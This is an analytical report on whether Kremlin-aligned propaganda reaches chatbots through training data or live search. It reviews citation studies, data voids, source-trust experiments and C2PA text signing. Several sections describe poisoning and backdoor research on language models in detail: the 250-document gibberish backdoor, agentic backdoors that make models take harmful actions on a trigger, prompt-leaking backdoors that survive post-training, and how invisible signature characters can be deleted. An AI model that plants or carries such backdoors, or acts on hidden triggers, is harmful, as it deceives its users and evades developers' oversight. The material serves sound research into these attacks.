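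DFRLab suspects a strategy to shape the historical record of the war, but it doesn't identify who added the links. In the Ukrainian edition, many of the links are in articles about Russian military losses, which Kremlin agents would be unlikely to want to publicise. It seems more likely that editors searched for reports of a local event and cited the first page that described it.

Developers usually strip the footnotes, so a true sentence with a bad footnote does a model no harm. DFRLab sorted the Wikipedia articles by subject, not by whether the sentences citing Pravda were true, so the 1,907 links are not a count of planted falsehoods.

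Links from other websites matter more for crawling. ISD found 919 sites outside the network that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. Its analysts then read one page from each of the 303 sites in English:

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, with no further warning | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned influence operation | 3% |
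| Link only in a comment section or similar place | 5% |

The pages in the top row include articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes, though more than three quarters of the 303 sites published mainly commentary. The 81% mostly reflects how rarely writers say where their source comes from. ISD classified how each page presented the source, not whether the claim was true, so a page that linked to Pravda for an accurate quotation from a Russian minister would count.

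Links to a Pravda domain raise its link scores at Common Crawl, even when the linking article debunks Pravda. The linking article can also repeat a Pravda claim, which then enters the archive under a newspaper's name. A developer who blocks every Pravda domain would still collect that article.

### What Common Crawl holds

DFRLab's April 2026 audit found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from Pravda's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suggests that the domain's ranking in the crawler had risen, which fits the links ISD found in the same period. But the network also began moving its sites to a single domain, news-pravda.com, in autumn 2024. If DFRLab counted only the new domain, as its chart suggests, some of the increase may reflect the move.

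Even if all 40,000 pages were in one release of two billion, they would make up 0.002% of it. Olmo 3's pipeline kept about one in eighty captured pages, and at that rate it would keep about 500 of them. Olmo 3 used no crawl after December 2024, so it can have picked up very few of these pages. Datasets built from later crawls are more likely to contain them.

DFRLab calls the total "paltry" beside the whole archive, yet it expects the articles to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document result, which concerned backdoors rather than beliefs. A few hundred pages might well matter for a village that nobody else writes about, but on the invasion of Ukraine as a whole, they would compete with a vast amount of other text. The audit covered only English, and DFRLab expects a greater imbalance in languages with less training data.

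DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned Pravda's articles, because the network published most of them after Llama 3.1's training data cut-off. Its tests on other propaganda, described in the opening section, succeeded with RT's article and CGTN's press release but failed with Reliable Russian News and with Glassbridge's sites, whose archived pages were empty.

Repetition may explain the difference between RT and Reliable Russian News. Common Crawl had at least 17 captures of the one RT article, while its nearly 10,000 pages of Reliable Russian News could be thousands of different articles, each captured once or twice. The same may be true of Pravda's 40,000 pages. The network posts some stories on several of its sites, but duplicate removal would delete many of those copies.

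A newer base model would make a direct test possible, but because Pravda copies other sources, a model that completed one of its articles might have learned the text from RT or Telegram. Bad translations could help identify the source. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) lists among its references an English headline from February 2025 that begins "Tsrushnik's confession". The software had apparently failed to translate a Russian slang word for a CIA officer. A model that reproduced the article with this mistake would very probably have trained on Pravda's version or a copy of it.

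### The dispute over the 33%

The most widely quoted figure about the network comes from NewsGuard, which reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in a third of their answers. Some news sites presented this as evidence about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) says that the articles had "made their way into the bots' training data". But NewsGuard's report, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), says the network infiltrated chatbots' "retrieved data", which means live search.

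Alyukov and colleagues, a team from Manchester and Bern, ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They entered 13 questions in the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces, in four separate sessions in each city, and collected 416 answers.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) |
| Questions | Based on false stories from the network; full list unpublished | 5 from NewsGuard, 5 that closely match obscure Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
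| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Other answers | 48.2% identified the disinformation; 18.2% were inconclusive | 95% did not support the claim |

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard relied on obscure questions. Obscurity can't explain much of the gap, because ten of their own 13 questions were just as narrow. The wording of the questions may matter more. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, cites reporting by the Swiss newspaper NZZ that NewsGuard had confirmed writing prompts in which a chatbot only had to agree with a falsehood. The later study also left out at least six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, which may have performed worse than the ones it tested.

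They also object that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The breakdown in The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* separates the two, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted the borderline cases without the full questions and answers. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, and its *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* promotes the company's data as the remedy.

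The 5% figure also rests on only 13 questions, each accounting for 32 of the 416 answers, so a different set of questions could have changed it a great deal. It is still better evidence than the 33% because Alyukov and colleagues published their questions and data. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users see Kremlin falsehoods, since few people ask about topics such as secret laboratories in Armenia.

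### Do data voids explain it?

Alyukov and colleagues tested whether chatbots cite Pravda because of "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web so that models repeat certain claims, or because of data voids, subjects on which there are few other sources. All 34 answers that cited Pravda, 8% of the total, came from the narrow questions, and none from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda on all kinds of subjects. They conclude that chatbots cite it when they can find little else.

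This is convincing for the citations but less so for the false answers. Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, going by the paper's percentages. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini may have repeated false claims from the question, another website or its training data. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the models made claims up.

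Most of the 34 citations came with some warning. Of the answers that didn't use Pravda as support, about two thirds said the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, but a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer named a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

Data voids and grooming are also compatible. A network that republishes nearly everything from pro-Kremlin channels will sometimes be the only source on a subject, whether or not it planned to be. Anyone trying to influence chatbots would expect to succeed on those subjects first, because a chatbot is less likely to rely on Pravda when it finds plenty of good pages. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network exploiting data voids would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is some evidence against careful targeting, but copying everything takes little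 effort and still fills the voids. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, described the problem in terms of data voids a few months later in *AI and Data Voids* (2025).

Neither study compared answers with live search on and off, so the studies can show that chatbots found Pravda pages, but not whether Pravda's text influenced the chatbots' answers through training.

### Questions about a Latvian election

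A much larger study from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga found that data voids can't be the whole explanation. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. Over ten weeks they put 54 questions in three languages to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews, and recorded which sources the answers cited. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an article from an Estonian blog about propaganda, gives separate figures for state-owned sources.

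| Language of the question | Answers citing a source owned by a hostile state | Answers citing a source owned or influenced by one |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 17.8% | 34.6% |
| English | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 1.4% | 4.0% |

Counting "influenced" sources nearly doubles the Russian figure, and that category depends on the researchers' judgement. The most cited source overall was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that they assessed as following Kremlin narratives. But the difference between languages is clear with or without influenced sources, and Russian answers used hostile sources more often than Latvian answers did on 52 of the 54 questions.

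In this election, the Pravda network supplied only 1% of the assistants' citations of hostile sources, despite publishing millions of articles. The assistants cited the Russian foreign ministry, Sputnik and other institutions that are open about their origin far more often. A chatbot may still repeat a claim that Pravda spread first if it finds the claim on another site.

Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, such as history, language policy and minority rights. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, up to 80% of answers cited a hostile source. Much of the Russian-language writing on that question comes from Russia or from outlets sympathetic to it, so a subject can be well covered in one language and close to a data void in another.

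A companion test during Sweden's election had a similar result. Among 13,476 answers, 20.9% of those in Russian cited a hostile source, compared with 0.1% in Swedish and less than 1% in Arabic and Somali. An earlier study by ISD found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine. The language of the question made little difference, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia, but the study covered English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, not Russian.

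Most of the variation seems to come from live search. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, but Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers and AI Overviews in 20%. Claude's figure was 41.4% and OpenAI's 16.8%. Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the state news agency RIA Novosti, which suggests a change to its search filters rather than to the model. The researchers also saw no rise in hostile citations before the vote, so they blame the assistants' search practices more than a coordinated campaign.

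An answer that cites a hostile source can still be accurate. For example, Claude used Russia's Central Election Commission to describe how Latvians vote, even though Latvian official sources give the same information. Answers to factual questions were mostly accurate, but only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. Because the study mainly counted cited sources, it can't show whether state-written training text also influenced the wording of the answers.

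### Questions chosen because coverage is thin

In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses websites for disinformation, tested language models on data voids. It chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated these claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

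GDI counts a claim as repeated even when the answer adds a warning. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened, Claude reported the Russian Defence Ministry's claim and added that it had found no independent confirmation. This is a good answer, but by GDI's definitions it repeats the claim with a warning. Mistral presented claims as true in 48% of the answers that repeated them, or about 34% of all its answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question also varied widely, from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

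The Volnoye answers are among the clearest examples of live search. Russian state media reported the capture on 19 July 2026, and Mistral described it as a fact "as of August 2026", too soon for training to explain it. GDI's 70% therefore shows what can happen when a chatbot searches a data void, but it does not measure how often users ask such questions or what the models learned in training.

GDI also tried hiding 191 known sites from Claude's search. These sites had turned up for 30 of 34 answers, but for only one when they were on the exclusion list. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though these numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. Sites not on the list may have carried the same claims, or the wording of the questions may have suggested them. Blocking the original publisher may be too late once other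 sites have repeated a claim.

Claude sometimes searched the web without citing any sources, so an answer with no link is not evidence that the claim came from the model's training data. This affects every study that counts citations.

The British think tank Demos also built its questions from propaganda, but used articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice instead of the Pravda network. The foundation is a fake human rights group that the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos took 50 claims from ten articles and tested five models on them in English, German and French. One claim was that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

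The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers. In 16.6%, they endorsed a claim or treated the foundation as a legitimate participant in the debate, and in 30.9% they discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI replied that its model in the test, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and was never the public ChatGPT. The results are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary users saw in the summer of 2026.

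Carl Miller, who led the research, attributes the results to live search, which he distinguishes from attacks on training data. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) counts 437 different links to the foundation's material across 3,000 answers. flyingpenguin objects that the test can't separate live search from training data as the source of an answer. That objection is fair for answers without a link. When an answer includes a working link to a specific article, live search is the better explanation, because models seldom reproduce exact web addresses from training data.

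Miller also argues that the foundation set up its pages for machines, because 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin points out that a standard plugin for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, adds this setting automatically, and that Demos's own page has it. Like Pravda's sitemap, the setting makes a site easier to collect but is poor evidence of intent.

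### Tests with search switched off

The Institute of the Estonian Language put 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives to 60 models and scored each answer from 1 to 5, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* The questions were in English, Estonian and Russian, and some were deliberately manipulative. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the models had no web search or other outside tools, so their answers depended only on the question and on what they had learned in training. Versions of Claude took six of the top ten places, and Mistral's models finished in the bottom third.

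Mistral also did worse than Claude at warning users in GDI's test, which suggests that its weakness comes partly from the model and not only from the pages it finds. But the two tests used different Mistral models, and post-training could explain the difference as easily as pretraining could. The ranking could also be biased because another Claude model graded the answers, although propaganda experts from Propastop checked its grading.

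A low score can't be traced to Pravda, because the model might have learned the same narrative from a Russian newspaper or a forum, or might agree too readily with loaded questions. A model with a high score may still have trained on the network's articles. To isolate the network's effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without its articles, much as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state scripts.

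## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Graf and colleagues and DFRLab both base their warnings on 250 poisoned documents that made models write gibberish after a trigger but did not teach any model a false claim. Other researchers have used planted text to make models take harmful actions, prefer one product over another or repeat medical falsehoods. The amount of text that produces one of these effects is a poor guide to the amount that produces another.

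### 250 documents at every model size

The 250-document result comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that makes roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

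The planted backdoor let the model write normally until a trigger appeared, then made it produce random text. The researchers compared the output's perplexity, or unpredictability, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. If n documents of average length L go into a dataset of D tokens, their share is

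r = nL / D

As D grows and n stays the same, the share shrinks. The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would need to keep the share at the smallest model's level.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
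| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| Hypothetical large model | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | about 312,500 |

Souly and colleagues found that attacking the 13-billion-parameter model took no more planted documents than attacking the smallest one. A larger dataset therefore gives an attacker more places to put the same 250 documents. Before this study, researchers usually described attacks by the share of data an attacker controlled, which made large models look safer.

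The last row of the table is an extrapolation that nobody has tested. Developers also often train small models for much longer than Souly and colleagues did. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, while no model in the study was trained on more than about 40 per parameter. That much extra clean text might gradually remove a backdoor.

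The figure of 250 doesn't hold for every attack. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. The number of planted examples again predicted success better than their share. But in one version, where some training batches consisted entirely of planted examples, the attack needed about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,100 in total. Packing planted examples together makes each one less effective, which probably explains part of the difference.

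When the researchers instead planted the German backdoor during fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, 50 to 90 examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Raising the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, cut the number needed from 90 to 20. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number needed hardly depends on dataset size for a given behaviour and training method.

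### Why a false claim faces competition

A trigger that never occurs in clean text has no other meaning for the model to learn. Almost every false claim has rivals, because other pages give the true account. A toy model that only counts what it has read illustrates the difference. If f texts continue a prompt in the planted way and t texts continue it in another way, the toy model produces the planted version with probability

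P = f / (f + t)

An unused trigger has no true pages competing with it (t = 0), so the planted version wins whatever the size of the dataset. If 250 pages support a false claim and 25,000 true pages contradict it, P is about 1%. If the developer collects ten times as much text of the same kind, t grows tenfold, and the attacker needs ten times as many pages to keep P the same.

Real language models don't simply count, because they also generalise from related text and need some repetition to learn even an unopposed pattern, since 100 documents were not enough. But the toy model suggests that the important quantity for a false claim is its share of the text on the same subject, not the number of planted documents or their share of the whole dataset. In a data void, as with bixonimania in April 2024, t is close to zero, and a false claim should be nearly as easy to plant as a backdoor.

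*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) comes closest to testing how much planted text it takes to change a model. The researchers took finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. Some statements gave the right answer and the rest gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. The researchers varied the proportion of wrong statements and wrote the statements in several styles, from social media posts to encyclopedia entries.

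| Share of statements that were false | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The models favored the false version less often than its share of the statements would suggest, presumably because they had already learned the true one in their original pretraining. Even when the statements were evenly split, the models favored the true version. Churina and colleagues report in their abstract that a false share of 50% or more flips more than half of the answers, but their results show this only at 90% and above.

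These percentages can't be compared with Souly and colleagues' 0.00016%, which is a share of all training text. Churina and colleagues trained only on statements about the chosen facts, so a 10% share in their experiment could correspond to a tiny share of a real dataset. The planted text also came at the end of training, as in Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted news. When every statement was false, a shift became visible after only about 100,000 tokens.

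The models shifted more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, although the common facts must have appeared far more often in their earlier training data. This doesn't fit the idea that well-known facts are safer. The models may have started with a stronger preference for the right answer on common facts, which left more room for that preference to fall. Continued pretraining on a narrow dataset may also override old knowledge so easily that the result reveals little about what happens when false and true accounts are mixed in ordinary pretraining.

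### Medical misinformation

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted false medical text in The Pile and trained models on the result. Their smallest attack replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (one million of 100 billion) with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The resulting model was more likely to produce harmful medical content than one trained on clean data.

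For false claims, this result is more worrying than the gibberish backdoor, because the planted articles needed no trigger and vaccines are far from a data void. But the web already contains plenty of misinformation about vaccines, so the articles reinforced a position that The Pile very probably included already. The study also measured harmful content in general, whereas most laundering is about a particular claim. A model can become a little more likely to repeat familiar errors without learning any new claim.

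Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, such as Meta's Llama 2, would take 40,000 articles. They multiplied both the dataset and the number of articles by 20, which assumes that the effect depends on the planted articles' share of the dataset. If it depended on their number, as it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, 2,000 articles would still be enough. The larger estimate seems more plausible for a subject like vaccines, where accurate text grows along with the dataset, but probably not for a newly invented disease.

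The amount of accurate text a false claim has to compete with also varies widely between medical subjects. According to the study's supplement, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent of the medical concepts counted in The Pile, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. If competition matters, a false claim about a rarely prescribed drug should take less planted text than one about strokes. Testing this properly would require planting false claims about common and rare subjects in datasets of different sizes, with a backdoor in the same data for comparison. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

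### What remains after post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, and then post-trained the models. They tested four effects, including the same kind of gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues later tested without post-training.

| Planted effect | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
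|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Remained, in up to 100% of answers |
| Revealing the text of a private prompt | Yes | Remained; above 1 billion parameters, models leaked more than clean ones did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or getting a factual comparison wrong | No | Remained, as a consistent tilt towards the planted answer |

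Zhang and colleagues also tried lower poison rates, but only for gibberish, their most effective attack. It survived post-training at 0.001% of tokens. They tested the attacks in the other three rows only at 0.1%, so their results don't show whether those would survive at lower rates.

The last row is belief manipulation, which took a lot of text. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 product preferences and 50 false comparisons, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The planted text was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, which is about a million for each of the 100 if they divided it evenly. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens for their whole backdoor. Graf and colleagues, who measured preferences in much the same way at rates down to 0.001%, found that post-training removed most of the shift. The evidence that a planted preference can survive post-training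 is therefore good when the attacker uses a great deal of text, but much weaker when the attacker uses little.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could alter 0.1% of a training dataset, because altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would alter up to 0.27% of the one they used. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that dataset but at most 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, so even rewriting all of Wikipedia would alter less than 0.1% of that mix. An institution that publishes as much as the Chinese state media do could reach 0.1%, at least within a single language.

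Souly and colleagues found that post-training can remove some backdoors almost completely. They tested this on their German backdoor by training the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and a larger set brought it close to zero in Pythia. But this training taught nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour, so developers would get the same benefit only if their ordinary post-training happened to oppose whatever the attacker had planted.

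That may explain much of the pattern in the table. Safety training directly opposes compliance with harmful requests, and the backdoor meant to produce it did not survive. Ordinary post-training doesn't cover how to respond to a meaningless trigger or which printer is better, and those effects lasted longer. The explanation is only partial, because Graf and colleagues' post-training also didn't oppose the planted preferences but still greatly weakened them.

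In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models to take a harmful action in response to a trigger, then trained them as agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens and kept all the post-training data clean. In the most effective version of the attack, the finished agent took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts when the model had 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% when it had 1.7 billion and 92.7% when it had 4 billion. In a second version, the largest model reached only 10.5%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never took the action, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

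Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would with one, though an agent that many people use all day does make many attempts. Some effect remained in the largest model when only 0.0005% of the tokens were planted, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack also succeeded less often right after pretraining than after the first stage of post-training, when the model learned the format in which the backdoor could appear. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss the backdoor.

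Hu and colleagues warn that larger models may be even more vulnerable. Their three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment isolates the effect of size, but the largest has only 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only when testing whether models revealed private prompts. Hu and colleagues also did not test false claims about the world, which are very different from actions set off by a trigger.

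### Whether a trusted source counts for more in training

Laundering helps a claim get past filters that favour respectable sites and prose. It would have more effect if the model also learned more from a sentence in a newspaper than from the same sentence in a forum post. Several experiments suggest that this can happen, but all those with realistic language used fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on a small amount of extra text.

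Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of style in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies for each, in different styles, such as newspaper and social media, and with conflicting birth dates, universities and employers. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both sets and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. This was the newspaper version 60.7% of the time against social media and 63.9% against novels, where 50% would mean no preference. Text with correct spelling got the higher probability 59.5% of the time against text with mistakes.

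The preference for newspaper style over social media style varied widely by type of fact. It was 77.6% for birth dates but only 52.5% for employers. Still, the experiment separates style from content, unlike Omar's study of medical claims. The preference for newspaper style was stronger in larger models and also appeared in models trained mainly on Chinese.

Li and colleagues think models pick up this preference because newspapers usually agree with the rest of the training text and novels often don't. They tested this by adding plain biographies that, for some of the people, backed the novel-style version nine to one. The model then favoured novel-style text about the other people too. When the extra biographies backed both versions equally, the preference disappeared. If they are right, models give newspaper style extra weight only as long as most newspaper text is consistent with the rest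 of the training text, and large amounts of machine-written news could gradually remove that advantage.

### Training with labelled sources

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues removed style altogether and instead marked each statement with one of two random strings of letters, each standing for a source. Neither string meant anything to the model at the start, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from the experiment.

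The researchers used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. In the first stage, they trained the model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each labeled with its source, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. The reliable source's statements always matched the answers. For example, if it identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The unreliable source's statements never matched. In the second stage, they trained the model on statements from both sources about new aliases, without questions and answers that could show which statements were right.

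Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the statement had come from the reliable source. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each label in the second. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions with different labels and aliases. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

In a variation of the first stage that is more relevant to laundering, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the reliable source wrong 5% of the time and the unreliable source right 5% of the time. The model then learned more from the reliable source's false statements than from the unreliable source's true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. A claim planted in a newspaper that is nearly always right would be in much the same position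 as the reliable source's false statements.

Another result suggests that the effect comes partly from the model discounting the unreliable source. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a label it had never seen than on those with the reliable label. They could not explain this, and the result reversed when they combined the two stages.

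*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar test with more realistic source names. Researchers fine-tuned a model on conflicting descriptions of chatbots, attributed to the fictitious outlets TechNews and BusinessNews. For some chatbots, the training data also included examples of the chatbot's behavior, which matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. When asked about the remaining chatbots, the model tended to recall the more reliable outlet's description.

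It is uncertain how far these findings apply to pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained one very small model from scratch and got a weak effect, but they used number puzzles, not news. They also found that the effect weakened as they increased the batch size (the number of examples the model learns from at once), and commercial developers use very large batches. Model size, however, suggests a stronger effect in commercial models, which are far larger than any in these experiments.

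Another difference is that every statement in these experiments carried its source's name or code, whereas developers often train on a page's text without its web address. An article still carries a kind of label if it begins with a news agency's name or is written in a recognisable newspaper style. A planted comment under the article may gain some of the article's credibility because it is in the same document, but nobody has tested this. If a developer uses a model to rewrite all web pages in the same encyclopedic style, much of the difference between newspaper and forum text disappears before training.

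### Sources in the prompt

Most research on how models weigh sources puts the documents in the prompt, as live search does. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's SMeL Test, models often copied figures from fan fiction when they had no better source. The test also included pairs of documents, one reliable and one not, with slightly different figures. The models did much better on these, and those that reason at length before answering did best. So the models could use differences in quality when they had sources to compare.

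The advantage shrank when the unreliable source looked like a reliable one. Ahdritz and Kleiman took 413 pairs of real articles about the same events, one from Reuters and the other from a site that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had marked as unreliable. They gave the two articles in each pair conflicting versions of a trivial detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Models made more mistakes on these pairs than on the invented documents, possibly because both articles read like news. Storm-1516's fake local newspapers also rely on looking like real news sources.

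Repeating a claim can also matter more than the credibility of its source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models' answers followed governments and newspapers more often than individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information was enough to reverse this. Someone who can't get a claim into a newspaper may therefore do as well by posting it several times, if live search returns the copies.

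How much a model trusts a source with a good record also depends on the subject. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models the records of two fictional villagers who forecast river levels. One had been right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. All six models gave more weight to the better forecaster's new forecasts. Five also gave more weight to that forecaster's natural explanations of local events, such as a fever, but hardly any extra weight to explanations involving spirits.

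Models must have learned during training to prefer newspapers and good forecasters, but they may have learned particular facts before they had that preference. A model might absorb a claim early in pretraining and only later pick up signs that its source was poor. The prompt experiments can't show which came first. The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that a source's record can affect what a model learns, but they are weak evidence of how strong the effect would be in training on trillions of tokens.

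## Signatures, watermarks and disclosure of training data

A filter that uses only a page's text and web address can't distinguish a newspaper's reporting from a paid press release on the same site. A reliable record of where text came from could help. Publishers can sign their text or supply it directly, AI companies can mark what their models write, and developers can disclose what they trained on.

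| Record | Who makes it | What it shows | Where it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Publisher | Who signed the text, and whether it has changed since | Copying and text extraction |
| Licensed feed | Publisher and developer | Which publisher supplied the text | Outsiders never see it |
| Watermark | Company that runs the model | That its model probably wrote the text | Rewriting and translation |
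| Training summary | Developer | Main datasets and most-crawled sites | Common Crawl and licensed text appear without a list of sites |

### Signing text

The main standard for signed files is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA. Under the C2PA (2026) specification, a publisher's software records statements about a file, such as when someone made it and how they edited it. It also computes a hash of the content, then signs the statements and the hash with a private key. A reader's software checks the hash to detect any change to the content, and checks that the signature matches the publisher's certificate.

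A photograph has room for this record inside its file, but plain text doesn't. Version 2.3 of the standard, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, added support for plain text. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation of a software library. The last column below is a judgement based on how extraction software usually works.

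| Text | Where the record goes | What extraction probably does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The page's head, which readers don't see; it holds the record or a link to it | Removes it, because the software keeps only the main text |
| Source code and similar files | A comment | Keeps it, if the developer keeps comments |
| Plain text | Invisible characters after the last word | Keeps it, unless the software deletes unusual characters |

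The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally choose between two forms of the character before them. There are 256 of them, one for each value a byte can take, so a long enough string can encode any file. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this use breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines the characters. C2PA recommends the method only where no other is feasible, according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another library.

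A record can survive copying and still fail the check, because the hash covers all the visible text. The check fails in the same way whether someone tampers with the text, copies only the last paragraph, or uses extraction software that drops a caption. Anyone who wants to hide a text's origin can delete the invisible characters without changing a visible word. A missing signature isn't suspicious, because hardly any text has one yet.

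Developers could avoid much of this by checking signatures before extracting the text, then storing the signer's name with each document. Common Crawl archives the raw page, including its head, so a record there would still be available, but if the head only links to the record, the archive may not include it. The published descriptions of the Olmo 3 and FineWeb pipelines include no such check, but both are older than C2PA's support for plain text.

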